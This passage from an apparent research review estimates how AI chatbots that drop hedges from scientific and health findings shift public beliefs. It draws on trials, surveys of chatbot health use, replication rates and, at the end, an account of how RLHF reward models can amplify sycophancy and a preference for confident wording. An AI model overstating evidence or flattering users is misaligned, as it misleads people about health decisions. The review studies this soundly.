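Other recent health trials measured outcomes other than belief. *Effects of Static and Conversational AI-Generated Messages on Colorectal Cancer Screening Intent* (2025) compared a chatbot, a single AI-written message, patient material written by experts, and no message. Among 960 people, including those who had not finished the survey, the chatbot raised the intention to take a stool test by 12.9 points compared with no message and 5.8 points compared with the expert material. It raised the intention to have a colonoscopy by 4.2 points compared with no message, but did not differ significantly from the expert material. The single AI message raised both intentions about as much as the chatbot did.

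Here an AI text did at least as well as text written by experts, so the alternative to AI is not always better. But a person can intend to get screened without knowing accurately how much screening helps, and an exaggerated message might raise intentions more than an accurate one.

*AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (2025) used a setting closer to everyday searching. Its 2,004 American participants saw mock search results about raw milk, water fluoridation, artificial sweeteners and genetically modified organisms. Several of these topics are good tests of whether AI overstates certainty because the evidence on them is uncertain, but an attitude toward sweeteners can't be scored as correct or incorrect.

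A much larger trial may show whether the medical result holds for another model and country. According to the registry entry for *The Diagnostic and Triage Capacity of Laypeople-large Language Model Collaboration in China*, Huazhong University of Science and Technology enrolled 6,360 people and finished the trial in July 2025. The trial compared DeepSeek with a search engine for self-diagnosis and decisions about care. The university does not appear to have published the results.

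### How long the changes last

In the three-country trial, the chatbot's advantage had disappeared a week later. Chatbot users' discernment fell by 0.100 compared with the control group's, more than the original gain of 0.073, but the 95% interval for this decline is about −0.22 to +0.02, so the data fit anything from a reversal to no decline. The clearest drop was in India, where discernment also fell for claims the chatbot had never discussed.

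The American results were the opposite. When Americans saw a claim for the second time, all three groups that had received help did better than the control group, by 0.45 to 0.58 of a point. Jaidka and colleagues attribute this to the general effect of seeing an item again. But the control group saw repeated items too, so another plausible explanation is that Americans remembered the correction.

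Remembering that one claim is false is different from learning to spot others. Rani, Danry and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation*, followed 67 people for a month as they judged news items with and without a persuasive AI. Their accuracy rose by an average of 21% while they had its help. When they judged new items alone right after using it, their accuracy was 15.3% lower in week 4 than at the start. Their accuracy before they used the AI in each session did not change significantly. Everyone in the study used the AI, so fatigue could also explain the decline.

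Changes in belief about a specific claim can last longer. Rani and colleagues describe earlier experiments in which conversations with an AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories by 22%, and they call the effect durable. *Just the Facts* (2026) found that a single message tailored to the person's belief had about 79% of the effect of a full conversation, while a conversation about something else had no effect. Tailoring may explain why one message worked well in that study while the written fact-check in the three-country trial had no significant effect on discernment.

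The effects of corrections by human fact-checkers have varied just as much in how long they last. Jaidka and colleagues cite an experiment in Argentina, Nigeria, South Africa and the United Kingdom in which the improvement was still detectable after two weeks, and another on COVID-19 in which the effects disappeared within weeks.

An inflated health claim, like a conspiracy theory, is a specific belief, so studies of specific beliefs are a better guide to how long its effect lasts than studies of general skill. But participants in the conspiracy experiments discussed something they already cared about and received arguments that addressed their own reasons. Someone who reads in passing that a supplement "reduces" blood pressure has much less reason to remember it. Nobody has tested how long the added certainty lasts, so any figure for it is an assumption.

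### What true-or-false scoring misses

The trials of political claims and photographs treat each statement as true or false, so participants score higher as they become more certain of the right answer. In the UK trial, moving from mild to complete agreement with a true statement always counted as a gain in knowledge. This scoring is reasonable for a question such as where a photograph was taken, but not for a finding that the evidence only weakly supports.

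Suppose the evidence gives a 60% chance that a supplement works, and researchers label the claim "true" because most studies favor it. A reader who is 65% sure of the claim asks a chatbot and comes away 95% sure. On a true-or-false test, this would count as a 30-point improvement. But the reader's belief is now 35 points from what the evidence supports, up from 5, and the avoidable part of their Brier penalty has risen from 0.0025 to 0.1225. On this kind of test, a chatbot that removes hedges from claims labeled true would score better than one that keeps them, and its apparent advantage over search would come partly from making readers overconfident.

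Some health claims also don't fit the labels "correct" or "incorrect". *Correct Yourself, Keep My Trust* (2026), an experiment on how to correct a chatbot's errors, uses "Spinach is an exceptionally good source of iron" as an example of an incorrect statement. Spinach contains iron, and only the word "exceptionally" is wrong. A reader who concluded from the correction that spinach has no iron would also be wrong, but could get full marks for rejecting the statement.

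The scoring in the medical trial has a similar gap. Bean and colleagues asked people to name every condition they considered relevant, but counted an answer as correct if any one of them was on the doctors' list. Someone who had settled on a single diagnosis could score as well as someone who had sensibly kept three in mind. Participants also rated their confidence on a sliding scale, which could show whether chatbot users were surer of their wrong answers than people who had used search. The article's main text doesn't report those ratings, but the trial's data are public, so other researchers may be able to check.

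## Surveys and usage records on health and science questions

*From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026) reports that 34% of American adults use chatbots for at least one of eight health-related reasons. The figure comes from a June 2026 survey of 3,488 adults by Pew Research Center, a US polling organization, which asked the chatbot users among them about these reasons. The most common were getting health information quickly (28%) and finding out what was causing symptoms (25%). Chatbots seem especially likely to summarize research for the 22% who used them to learn about treatments.

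Use was much higher among adults under 30 (44%) than among those 65 and over (17%), and among college graduates (44%) than among people who had not studied beyond high school (23%). Any effect of chatbots on health beliefs would therefore be concentrated among younger and better-educated people.

KFF, a nonprofit that researches health policy, surveyed 1,343 adults in February and March for its *Tracking Poll on Health Information and Trust* (2026), and 32% said they had used an AI tool in the past year for advice about their physical or mental health. When KFF asked 2,480 adults in May how often they did this, 29% said at least monthly, up from 17% in June 2024. In a Gallup survey of more than 5,500 adults in late 2025, 25% reported having used AI for health information or advice (Raynes and Maese, *Americans Turning to AI to Supplement Healthcare Visits*).

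### Why the estimates differ

Another Pew survey seems to show far less use. *Where Do Americans Get Health Information, and What Do They Trust?* (Pasquini, Stocking and colleagues, 2026) found that 7% of adults got health information from chatbots often or extremely often in October 2025. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) gives a third Pew figure, 20%, from February 2026. The table compares the three questions.

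| Date | Question | Who answered | Share of all adults |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | How often do you get health information from AI chatbots? | Everyone | 7% often, 15% sometimes, 18% rarely |
| February 2026 | Do you ever use chatbots to get medical advice? | Chatbot users (49% of adults) | 20% yes |
| June 2026 | Do you ever use chatbots for any of these eight health reasons? | Chatbot users (51% of adults) | 34% yes to at least one |

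Chatbot use grew over this period, but the wording of the questions probably matters more. The October figure of 7% leaves out people who used chatbots sometimes or rarely. With them included, about 40% of adults had gotten health information from a chatbot, more than in June. People who have asked a chatbot once or twice can choose "rarely" when it is offered, but may say no to a yes-or-no question. The same thing seems to happen with news. In August 2025, 25% of adults told Pew Research Center that they got news from chatbots at least rarely (*Relatively few Americans are getting news from AI chatbots like ChatGPT*). Six months later, only 13% said yes when asked whether they used chatbots to get news.

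The later health questions also went only to people who had already said they use chatbots, as Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (2026) shows for June. "Medical advice" is also a narrow phrase, since someone who asks what high cholesterol means may not think of the answer as advice. The June list had eight items, which gave people more chances to recognize something they had done.

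"Often" is also vague. In KFF's May survey, 20% of adults said they used AI for health advice at least weekly, and some of them would probably call that "sometimes". Weekly and monthly figures are more useful for estimating an effect on the whole population because they give some idea of how many answers people read.

### What the companies' records show

Company records don't depend on people's memory. According to OpenAI's *AI as a Healthcare Ally* (2026), more than 40 million people worldwide ask ChatGPT about healthcare every day. About 200 million people do so each week, or one in four of ChatGPT's more than 800 million regular users. That works out to about 1.4 days a week for the average person in this group. Fortune's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Health in a push to become a hub* (2026) cites a slightly higher OpenAI figure, 230 million people a week, which includes questions about wellness.

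These totals include questions unrelated to medical evidence, such as the nearly 2 million messages a week that ChatGPT receives about health insurance. OpenAI also has a commercial interest in showing that people depend on its product for healthcare, and outsiders can't check its counts.

OpenAI reports that three in five US adults used AI for their health or healthcare within three months, which conflicts with the independent polls and is almost twice KFF's share for a whole year. But Axios' *40 million people turn to ChatGPT for health care* (2026) describes the survey behind OpenAI's report as a survey of ChatGPT users. In Pew's February survey, 44% of adults used ChatGPT. Three-fifths of them would be about 26% of all adults, which is close to Gallup's result.

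In Microsoft's *How people use Copilot for Health*, Costa-Gomes, Tolmachev and colleagues (2026) used a language model to classify more than 500,000 health conversations with Copilot from January 2026. About 22% of the conversations came from the United States. General health information was the largest category, at 40.7%. Questions about a person's own symptoms or test results made up 10.9%, and questions about managing a condition 8.0%.

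In the general category, 18.8% of conversations were about how treatments work, 11.9% about the causes, symptoms and risk factors of diseases, and 9.7% about healthy eating, supplements and food safety. Together, these topics made up about 16% of all the health conversations. Research and academic support, which includes literature reviews and exam preparation, made up another 11.6%. So roughly 28% of the health conversations were on subjects where an answer could easily restate a research finding.

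That is only a rough guide, because many of those answers would be textbook material, such as how insulin works, that doesn't need a hedge. But an answer about someone's own back pain could cite a small trial and overstate it. None of these surveys or company records shows how many answers restate a research finding, or how many of those findings are uncertain. Costa-Gomes and colleagues sorted conversations by what the user wanted and did not assess Copilot's replies. A company could fill this gap by having a model check the replies for research findings, much as Belem and colleagues had one compare rewrites with their sources.

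The mix of questions may also differ elsewhere. The Copilot data come from one product in one month, and January is when people make resolutions about diet and exercise. Costa-Gomes and colleagues left out business and educational accounts, and found that research and paperwork were much more common on desktop computers than on phones.

### AI summaries in search results

People can also read AI-written health information without asking for it, in the summaries above search results. In a February survey reported in Pew Research Center's *A majority of Americans overall say they read AI search summaries* (2026), 60% of adults said they ever read these summaries, 30% said they did not, and 10% were unsure. Among adults under 30, 72% said they read them.

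Only 49% of adults in the same survey used chatbots, so at least 11% read AI summaries but did not use chatbots. Surveys limited to chatbots miss these people. In Gallup's survey, which covered both kinds of AI, 61% of people who had used AI for health in the past 30 days had used a general chatbot, and 55% had used AI tools built into web search.

The number of people who read AI summaries about health is harder to estimate. KFF found that 68% of adults had used a search engine for health information in the past year, and suggested that many of them may be getting AI-generated answers without asking for them. If 68% search for health information and 60% read AI summaries, then between 28% and 60% of adults do both. But some of them may have read summaries only on other topics, such as films or recipes. People may also read a summary without noticing that AI wrote it, which would make the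 survey figures too low.

Unrequested summaries could matter as much as chatbot answers, because automatic advice had as strong an effect as requested advice in the experiments by Marcoccia and colleagues.

### News and countries outside the United States

None of these surveys measures how many people get science news from chatbots, so the nearest figures are for news in general. In Pew's August 2025 survey, 2% of Americans often got news from chatbots and 7% sometimes did. The Reuters Institute's *Digital news report 2026* (2026) surveyed almost 100,000 people in 48 markets. The University of Oxford, where the institute is based, says weekly use of chatbots for news rose from 7% to 10% in a year. The share who get science news this way each week must be below 10%, because science is only part of the news.

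Use of chatbots for news doubled in South Korea and Spain but did not increase in the United Kingdom or the United States, according to PPC Land's *News sites are dying*, an article on the Reuters Institute report. Only 1% of people called chatbots their main source of news. Young people use them more, with 17% of those aged 18 to 24 getting news from a chatbot every week, according to The Decoder's *More people get news from AI chatbots but trust remains low*.

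Models tend to drop hedges when they summarize or simplify text, and both are popular uses of chatbots for news. The Decoder reports that 34% use them for summaries and 30% to simplify the news. However, survey questions about "news" may not count someone who asks a chatbot whether coffee is good for the heart. In Pew's February survey, 42% of American adults used chatbots to search for information, more than three times as many as used them for news.

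Across 27 markets, 4% of people who used chatbots for news said they always or often clicked through to the sources, compared with 19% for search results. So if a chatbot drops a hedge from a news story, most of its readers won't see the original wording.

### What people do with the answers

Many people who ask AI about their health also see a doctor. In KFF's March poll, 58% of those who had asked AI about their physical health followed up with a doctor or other provider, as did 42% of those who had asked about their mental health. In Gallup's survey, 59% of those who had used AI for health in the past 30 days used it for research before seeing a doctor, and 56% used it afterward.

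A doctor could correct a patient's exaggerated belief only if the patient mentions it. The figures describe people asking about their own health, often with an appointment in mind. People have less reason to raise general scientific findings with a doctor, so they probably follow up on them less often.

Gallup found that 14% of recent users had skipped a healthcare visit in the past 30 days because of information or advice from AI. Raynes and Maese estimate that this represents 14 million adults. But 14% of the quarter of adults who had used AI for health would be only about 9 million, so the estimate must use a larger base. According to West Health-Gallup's *Avoided healthcare visit due to AI-generated healthcare information (last 30 days)*, 2,407 people answered this question, well over a quarter of the sample.

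There is less evidence on whether people check AI answers against other sources. KFF's June report suggests that few users of social media or AI do so, but its figures cover only social media. Of those who got health information on social media, 36% checked with a doctor at least most of the time and 35% consulted another online source. Chatbot users may behave differently, particularly when an answer includes links.

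People who use chatbots for health information rate it higher for helpfulness than for accuracy. In Pew Research Center's June survey, 47% of these users found the information extremely or very helpful, 48% found it somewhat helpful, and 5% found it of little or no help. Pew reports that in October 2025, 18% of users considered the information extremely or very accurate and 23% considered it not too accurate or not at all accurate, with most of the rest in between. By comparison, 65% of people who got health information from doctors and other providers rated it highly accurate.

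In KFF's March poll, 69% of people who had used AI for physical health trusted it at least "a fair amount" to provide reliable health information. In Gallup's survey, 33% of recent users trusted it, including 4% who trusted it strongly. The results differ partly because Gallup let people say they neither trusted nor distrusted the information, and a third of them did.

This skepticism may weaken the effect of overconfident wording, since people who consider a chatbot only somewhat accurate may discount what it tells them. But people's opinions of chatbots in general do not reliably predict how they react to a particular answer. In the experiments by Steyvers and colleagues, people overestimated the accuracy of the answers they read. The people most exposed to chatbot answers are also the least skeptical. In the October survey, 45% of those who often got health information from chatbots rated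 it highly accurate, compared with 13% of less frequent users.

People have also become more confident that they can spot errors. In 2024, KFF's *Health Misinformation Tracking Poll* found that 56% of adults were not confident they could tell true from false information from chatbots. By May 2026, 56% were confident they could do this with health information, as were 69% of those who used AI for health at least monthly. Even if they are right, being able to spot false claims would often not help them notice when a chatbot has left out a finding's uncertainty.

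### Belief in vaccine myths

KFF's May survey also asked about false claims, and the results could be a sign that chatbots are misinforming people. Among adults who used AI for health advice at least weekly, 35% thought it was probably or definitely true that the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine had been proven to cause autism, compared with 20% of those who never used AI for health. The gap was wider for social media, at 37% of weekly users and 16% of those who never used it for health. Both associations remained after KFF adjusted for factors such as age, race and ethnicity, education and political party.

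The survey questioned people only once, so it can't show whether they believed the claim before they started using chatbots. People who distrust doctors may be more likely both to doubt vaccines and to ask a chatbot instead. KFF found that people without a trusted health care provider were more likely to believe vaccine myths. For example, 46% of them thought COVID-19 vaccines had killed more people than the virus had, compared with 24% of people with a trusted provider. In the March poll, 18% of people who used AI for health said a major reason was that they had no regular provider or couldn't get an appointment. KFF does not list having a trusted provider among the factors it adjusted for in its analysis of AI use.

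What people saw on social media could also explain some of the association with AI. In Pew's October survey, 61% of people who got health information from chatbots at least sometimes also got it from social media. KFF does not report comparing AI users with non-users who had similar social media habits.

Even if chatbots did cause some of these beliefs, they probably did not do so by exaggerating research findings. Research has not found that the vaccine causes autism, so a chatbot that overstated the evidence would push people away from the myth. KFF did not ask whether people had asked chatbots about vaccines or what the chatbots had told them. Weekly users make up 20% of adults, so even if AI caused the entire 15-point gap between them and people who never use it, it would raise the share of all adults who lean toward the claim by only 3 points.

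In the same KFF survey, people who used AI for health at least occasionally were somewhat more likely than those who never did to be in a "mixed middle" group. People in this group believed some of the four vaccine myths but not others, and answered "probably" rather than "definitely" at least half the time. This result fits poorly with the idea that chatbots make people too certain. Here too, though, unsure people may be more likely to ask a chatbot. Surveying the same people before and after they begin using AI for health would at least show which came first.

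## Estimating the effect on a whole population

Nobody has measured how much a whole population's beliefs shift when AI systems remove uncertainty from scientific findings. Surveys of AI use and experiments on AI text and its readers allow a rough estimate, but it is only an illustration because the studies used different people, texts and scales.

Suppose every person who uses AI for health reads one AI-written finding. The average shift in belief across all adults is then

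mean shift = u × s × d,

where u is the share of adults who use AI for health, s is the share of claims that AI makes more certain, and d is how far the added certainty moves a reader's rating.

*Quantifying the impact of misinformation and vaccine-skeptical content on Facebook* (Allen, Watts and Rand, 2024) used experiments with 18,725 people to estimate the effects of 13,206 links. According to MIT's Sloan business school, vaccine-related headlines in the data received 2.7 billion views, and posts flagged by fact-checkers received 0.3% of them. Flagged posts did more harm per view, but unflagged vaccine-skeptical content had 46 times their total effect on people's intention to get vaccinated. Removing a hedge from a finding is more like the unflagged content, because it has little effect on each reader and its total effect depends mostly on how many people read the finding.

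### Three cases

In the central case, u is 0.34, Pew's figure for the share of American adults who use chatbots for health. The value of s is 0.17, the average for the five models that Belem and colleagues tested on research abstracts. The value of d is 0.30, the difference between generic and hedged findings in the breadth ratings that Peters and colleagues collected.

The low case combines the 29% of adults who told KFF they ask AI about health at least monthly with the lowest inflation rate among the five models. The high case uses the rate at which Gemini 3.5 Flash made findings more certain when it rewrote them as newspaper sentences.

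| Case | u | s | d | Mean shift (points on a 1–5 scale) | Mean shift after subtracting deflation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.29 | 0.11 | 0.30 | 0.010 | 0.007 |
| Central | 0.34 | 0.17 | 0.30 | 0.017 | 0.014 |
| High | 0.34 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.051 | 0.031 |

In the central case, about 58 of every 1,000 adults change their ratings by 0.30 of a point, and the rest don't change theirs. The last column also includes the claims that AI made less certain, assuming they lower ratings by the same amount.

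The value of d is probably too high. It is an average that includes specialists and chatbots, and the effect on laypeople alone was probably about 0.24, which would reduce the central estimate to 0.014. It also measures how broadly readers think a finding applies, while added certainty should mainly affect whether they believe it. Hedging changed credibility ratings by only 0.14, which would reduce the central estimate to 0.008. Using the 5-point gap that Wu and colleagues found between plain and hedged AI answers, the average effect across all adults would be about 0.3 of a point on a scale from 0 to 100.

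Peters and colleagues argue that people who rated generics as broad were doing more than restating the sentence, because the past tense made findings seem narrower but slightly more credible. This is good evidence that participants distinguished breadth from credibility, but weaker evidence that they believed the broad version of the findings.

Some edits may have almost no effect. *Generic Language in the Communication of Health Research* (2025) found that people rated generic health headlines no broader or more important than past-tense ones. Other edits may both remove a hedge and add a phrase that makes the finding seem more conclusive. Peters and colleagues cite earlier studies in which undergraduates often found claims introduced by "demonstrates" or "shows" at least as conclusive as bare generics. Models writing in a newspaper style often add similar phrases, such as "Researchers have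 discovered", so d could be larger in the high case.

The share of people exposed could also be higher, because 60% of American adults read AI summaries in search results. If all of them read about health findings this way, the central estimate would rise to 0.031. But the average can never exceed d, even if every adult used AI and AI inflated every claim.

### How many people would meet an inflated claim

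The average effect can be tiny even if many people are affected. If AI inflates 17% of claims and each user reads ten, the chance that a user sees no inflated claims is 0.83^10, or about 16%. The other 84% of users, or 29% of all adults, would see at least one. About 23% of users, or 8% of adults, would see three or more.

People who ask ChatGPT about healthcare do so on about 1.4 days a week on average, and roughly 28% of health conversations with Copilot were on subjects where an answer could easily restate a research finding. At these rates, someone who asked one question on each of those days and read one finding in each relevant answer would reach ten claims in about six months. Many people would reach ten sooner, because a long answer can contain several findings.

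The calculation assumes that each claim is inflated independently of the others. In practice, inflation depends on the model and the request, and people tend to keep using the same product in the same way. If everyone used the least inflating of the five models, 70% of users would see at least one inflated claim in ten. If everyone used the most inflating, 92% would. In the extreme case, where some users always get inflated claims and the rest never do, only 17% of users, or 6% of adults, would see any, but all ten of the claims they saw would be inflated.

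### When firmer wording makes beliefs more accurate

Whether firmer wording helps depends on how likely the finding is to hold up. Suppose the wording raises a reader's belief from 0.6 to 0.8. If the finding has a 0.5 chance of holding up, the avoidable part of the Brier penalty rises from 0.01 to 0.09. If the chance is 0.9, it falls from 0.09 to 0.01. The original and firmer wordings do equally well when the chance is 0.7, halfway between the two beliefs.

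The halfway rule also works for averages. Suppose readers believe each of a set of findings with probability p, and firmer wording adds k. The average expected penalty then changes by

k² + 2k(p − r),

where r is the share of the findings that hold up, which replication projects can measure. The formula assumes that wording moves readers equally far on sound and unsound findings. If readers can partly tell which findings are implausible and resist firm wording for those, it does less harm than the formula implies.

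A 20-point shift is also much larger than the experiments suggest. If readers start with a belief of 0.60 and firmer wording raises it by 5 points, the difference Wu and colleagues found, readers become less accurate on average when fewer than 62.5% of the findings hold up.

### How often findings hold up

The largest recent replication project found a lower rate. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026) retested 274 claims from 164 papers published between 2009 and 2018, all of which had reported positive results. Most of the new studies were large enough to almost certainly detect an effect of the original size. The new studies found a statistically significant result in the same direction for 55.1% of the claims. When each paper counted equally, the figure was 49.3%, and another 9.7% of papers had significant results in the opposite direction.

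Health findings that reach the news hold up about as poorly. *Poor replication validity of biomedical association studies reported by newspapers* (Dumas-Mallet, Smith and colleagues, 2017) examined 156 studies linking a disease to something such as a gene or a habit. It counted a study as confirmed if a later meta-analysis agreed with it and the original effect was no more than twice as large as the pooled one. Overall, 48.7% of the studies were confirmed, but only 34.0% of those that were the first on their question were. The rate varied by field, from 26% in psychiatry to 63% in neurology.

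Journalists strongly preferred positive first results. Of the 405 first studies in the database, 174 found no effect, and newspapers covered none of those. An earlier paper on the same kind of research, *Replication Validity of Initial Association Studies*, recommends that reports of initial findings always describe them as tentative. A chatbot that drops the hedge from a news story about a new risk factor therefore removes it where readers most need it.

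Results may be even worse in sports and exercise science, which many people ask about. According to *Estimating the Replicability of Sports and Exercise Science Research*, only 28% of the studies in the field's first large replication project replicated.

Established medical practices do better. *A comprehensive review of randomized clinical trials in three medical journals* (Herrera-Perez, Haslam and colleagues, 2019) counts a trial as a reversal if it found an existing practice no better than an older or lesser one. For example, people in a weight-loss program who also got a wearable activity tracker lost 3.5 kg over two years, while those who only recorded their progress on a website lost 5.9 kg. Reversals made up 24% of the 1,644 trials that tested established practices. They made up 13% of all the randomized trials in the review, but many of those tested new treatments, which can't be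 reversed.

The share was lower in cancer care. *The frequency of medical reversals in a cross-sectional analysis of high-impact oncology journals* reports 64 reversals among 495 trials of established practices, or about 13%.

The table shows how the accuracy of readers' beliefs would change at each of these rates if firmer wording raised their belief from 0.60 to 0.65. A positive number means their beliefs would become less accurate.

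| Type of finding | Share that held up | Change in expected penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Sports and exercise science studies | 28% | +0.0320 + 0.0025 = +0.0345 |
| First studies of a disease link in newspapers | 34.0% | +0.0260 + 0.0025 = +0.0285 |
| All studies of disease links in newspapers | 48.7% | +0.0113 + 0.0025 = +0.0138 |
| Social and behavioral papers | 49.3% | +0.0107 + 0.0025 = +0.0132 |
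| Established medical practices in trials | 76% | −0.0160 + 0.0025 = −0.0135 |

So the same edit would tend to harm people who read about new research and help those who read about standard treatments. The last row is the least certain. Its 76% includes inconclusive trials as if the practice had held up, which makes the figure too high. But researchers have more reason to test practices they doubt, so untested practices may be sounder than those in the review.

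The rate for social science also depends on what counts as success. The replication project tried 13 measures, which gave rates from 28.6% to 74.8%. At the highest rate, firmer wording would improve accuracy. Van Aert, van Assen and López-Nicolás (2026), in *Evaluation of replication success*, found that one original study and one replication often don't contain enough information to settle whether a finding replicated. When they combined each pair of studies, they detected an effect in 59.2% to 81.3% of cases, depending on the method.

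These higher figures may be the fairer test of a sentence such as "asking questions increases liking", which means only that an effect exists. But readers may also take a firm sentence to mean that the effect is substantial. In the replication project, the median correlation fell from 0.25 in the original studies to 0.10 in the new ones, so an effect can replicate and still have much less practical importance than the original study suggested.

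### Whether AI drops the right hedges

Average replication rates are a good guide only if the findings that lose their hedges are typical. If models dropped hedges mainly from true findings, certainty inflation could make the public better informed. Belem and colleagues tested a similar question by prompting models to state whether they supported or opposed each research finding, and how confidently. The answers had almost no correlation (about −0.1) with how the models changed the certainty of the same findings. Such answers are an imperfect stand-in for the truth, but the result gives no reason to think that models drop hedges mainly from true findings.

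The hedges an AI system removes may not mark the weakest findings, since scientists in most fields hedge nearly everything. In medicine, official grades of evidence are a better guide to which findings are weak. In *What is the probability that higher vs lower quality of evidence represents*, Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues compared 150 Cochrane meta-analyses with their updated versions. They treated an estimate as probably true if it barely changed. With a 10% margin, the chance that an estimate passed this test fell by about 20% with each step down in grade. With a 5% margin, 53% of high-grade estimates passed, compared with 25% of the rest.

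This is a bigger difference than Gartlehner and colleagues found in their earlier study of evidence grades. If it is right, "may reduce" and "reduces" describe evidence of quite different reliability, and a model that turns one into the other discards useful information. But the test is strict, because an estimate could change by more than 10% without changing the conclusion about whether a treatment works. So 25% is far too low to use as the chance that a lower-grade claim is true.

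At the 49.3% replication rate, the central case raises the average expected penalty by about 0.0008 per adult for each finding that users read. This average increase is small, but for a reader who encounters an inflated claim, the avoidable part of the penalty more than doubles, from about 0.011 to 0.025.

Even the direction of the effect depends on the assumed starting belief. If that belief were 0.45 instead of 0.60, the break-even rate would be 47.5%, and firmer wording would make people slightly more accurate about social science.

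### Forgetting and repetition

The estimate describes beliefs just after reading. If readers keep only half of the added certainty by the time they use the information, the mean shift halves.

People who remember an exaggerated finding may never hear that it failed to replicate. Dumas-Mallet and colleagues found 234 newspaper articles about 35 first studies that later evidence contradicted. Only four articles reported a later null result and mentioned that it refuted the original claim. A chatbot could do better, because someone who asks again a year later may get an answer that includes the newer evidence.

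Repetition matters more when it concerns a single subject. If a reader's beliefs match the evidence exactly and inflated wording then moves five separate beliefs by 5 points each, the avoidable penalties add up to 5 × 0.05² = 0.0125. Moving one belief by 5 points five times gives a penalty of 0.25² = 0.0625, which is five times as large. This could happen to someone with a chronic illness who keeps asking about the same treatment. But the fifth confident answer probably moves a reader less than the first, since it adds little new information.

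### The same error in many answers

The formula treats errors as scattered across many subjects. One person reads an inflated claim about coffee and another reads one about vitamin D, so public opinion on each subject hardly changes. If everyone who uses AI for health instead read the same inflated claim about vitamin D from a popular AI system, the average rating of that claim would rise by 0.34 × 0.30, or about 0.10 of a point, which is six times the central estimate. The average over all findings would be no higher, but an error concentrated on one subject could affect sales of a supplement or support for a policy.

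More than 50 million users viewed one *Chicago Tribune* article about a doctor who died two weeks after a COVID-19 vaccination, according to CIDRAP's *Study*, a University of Minnesota news report on the Facebook research. The article got over six times as many views as all the flagged content combined.

Chatbots write a new answer each time, so their wording varies more than that of a shared article. Tests that produce only one rewrite per sentence can't show how often a model would drop the same hedge if thousands of people asked the same question. An AI summary for a common search could be more like the *Tribune* article if the search company shows everyone the same text.

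### Differences between groups

Averages for all adults also hide differences in use between age groups. With Pew's figures by age, the central estimate is 0.022 for adults under 30 and 0.009 for those 65 and over. Older people have more health problems, so a mistaken belief could matter more to them even though fewer of them use chatbots for health.

These figures assume that the groups react equally to wording and use similar products. Peters and colleagues found that psychologists and biomedical researchers were more sensitive to wording than laypeople, but graduates in other fields mostly resembled laypeople. Knowledge of the subject therefore seems to matter more than general education. College graduates use chatbots for health more than other people do, and their degrees probably do little to protect most of them from overconfident medical claims.

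### What people would have read instead

Exaggeration in the news offsets part of the estimate. To allow for this, let w be the share of AI users who would have read the news instead, and suppose the rest would have read an accurate account. Using the older estimate that human writers inflate about 30% of findings, the effective rate of inflation is

s − 0.30w.

With s at 0.17, the effect reaches zero when w is about 0.57, so AI would reduce total exaggeration if more than about 57% of users would otherwise have relied on the news. If all users would have, the central estimate would be −0.013. In the high case, the effect is at least 0.020 whatever people would have read.

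The break-even share is a very rough estimate because the two inflation rates aren't strictly comparable, but the offset could easily be larger than the effect.

For people who would otherwise have read nothing, the relevant comparison is with what they already believed. Suppose someone thinks a treatment has a 20% chance of working, and the evidence supports 70%. A hedged answer might bring them to 60% and an inflated one to 85%. The avoidable penalty, which is the squared distance from 70%, would fall from 0.25 to 0.01 with the hedged answer and to 0.0225 with the inflated one. AI that drops hedges can therefore leave the public better informed than it would otherwise be, even if hedged answers would inform it better.

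### A direct test

Researchers could answer both questions with one trial. They would recruit adults who already ask chatbots about health and science, and randomly assign them to one of three groups for several months. The first group would use an ordinary chatbot. The second would use the same chatbot with an added step that compares each answer with its sources and restores missing hedges and caveats. The third would use a search engine with AI summaries turned off. Participants would ask their own questions, so researchers could measure how often answers restate research in everyday use.

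The participants would state the probability that specific claims are true before the trial, soon after reading an answer, and again months later. Some of the claims should be about findings that other researchers are already retesting in replications or large trials. When those results arrive, the researchers could score participants' beliefs against them, without deciding in advance how much confidence the evidence deserved. They would compare the ordinary chatbot's group with the second group to measure the effect of lost uncertainty, and with the third to see whether people are better off with the chatbot than without it.

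Such a trial would have to be large. Assuming that beliefs vary by about 25 points from person to person, about 400 people per group would be enough to detect a 5-point difference with 80% power. But if only 17% of claims lose their uncertainty, the average difference per claim falls to 0.85 of a point, which would take about 13,600 people per group to detect. Asking each person about ten claims could reduce that to roughly 1,400 if the answers were independent. One person's answers usually resemble each other, so the number needed would be between 1,400 and 13,600.

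A smaller experiment could start immediately, because the social science replication project has produced outcomes for 274 claims. Researchers could have several models summarize the original abstracts, restore the lost hedges in half of the summaries, and ask readers how likely each finding was to replicate. This would show whether dropping hedges makes readers' predictions less accurate. Van Aert and colleagues warn that a single replication can be misleading, so the results would be meaningful only as averages over many claims. They also might not apply to medicine.

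To estimate the effect on the public from those results, researchers would need to know how many people read each answer. Allen and colleagues had view counts for Facebook links. Only chatbot companies have comparable records for their answers, though volunteers could provide a sample by sharing their chat histories.

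## Preference data and reward models

Developers train chatbots partly on people's choices between answers. If those people slightly dislike hedging, training can greatly change how a model writes. Several studies have found that human raters, and the reward models trained on their ratings, score hedged answers lower, but nobody has shown that this is why models overstate scientific findings.

### How training can amplify a small preference

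Developers usually fit a reward model's scores to people's choices with the Bradley-Terry rule, which dates from 1952. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two answers, then

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B)))).

The probability that raters choose A over B is the logistic function of the reward gap, r(A) − r(B). If two answers have the same score, raters choose each half the time. Equivalently, the gap is the natural logarithm of the odds that raters choose A. Suppose 60% of raters prefer "statins reduce cardiovascular events" to "statins may reduce cardiovascular events". The odds are 60 to 40, or 1.5, so the gap is ln 1.5 ≈ 0.405.

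A language model trained on the score alone could drift into strange text that happens to score well, so the developer subtracts a penalty for moving away from the starting model. The quantity to maximize is

average reward − β × distance from the starting model,

where the distance is the KL divergence, a standard measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ. A smaller β lets the model move further.

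Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, use this setup to study why models agree with users' mistakes. (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback, the usual name for this kind of training. They define β the other way up, so that a larger value means stronger training.) The best possible model multiplies the starting probability of each answer by e^(r/β) and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. The rescaling cancels out when we compare two answers, which leaves

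new odds = old odds × e^(gap/β).

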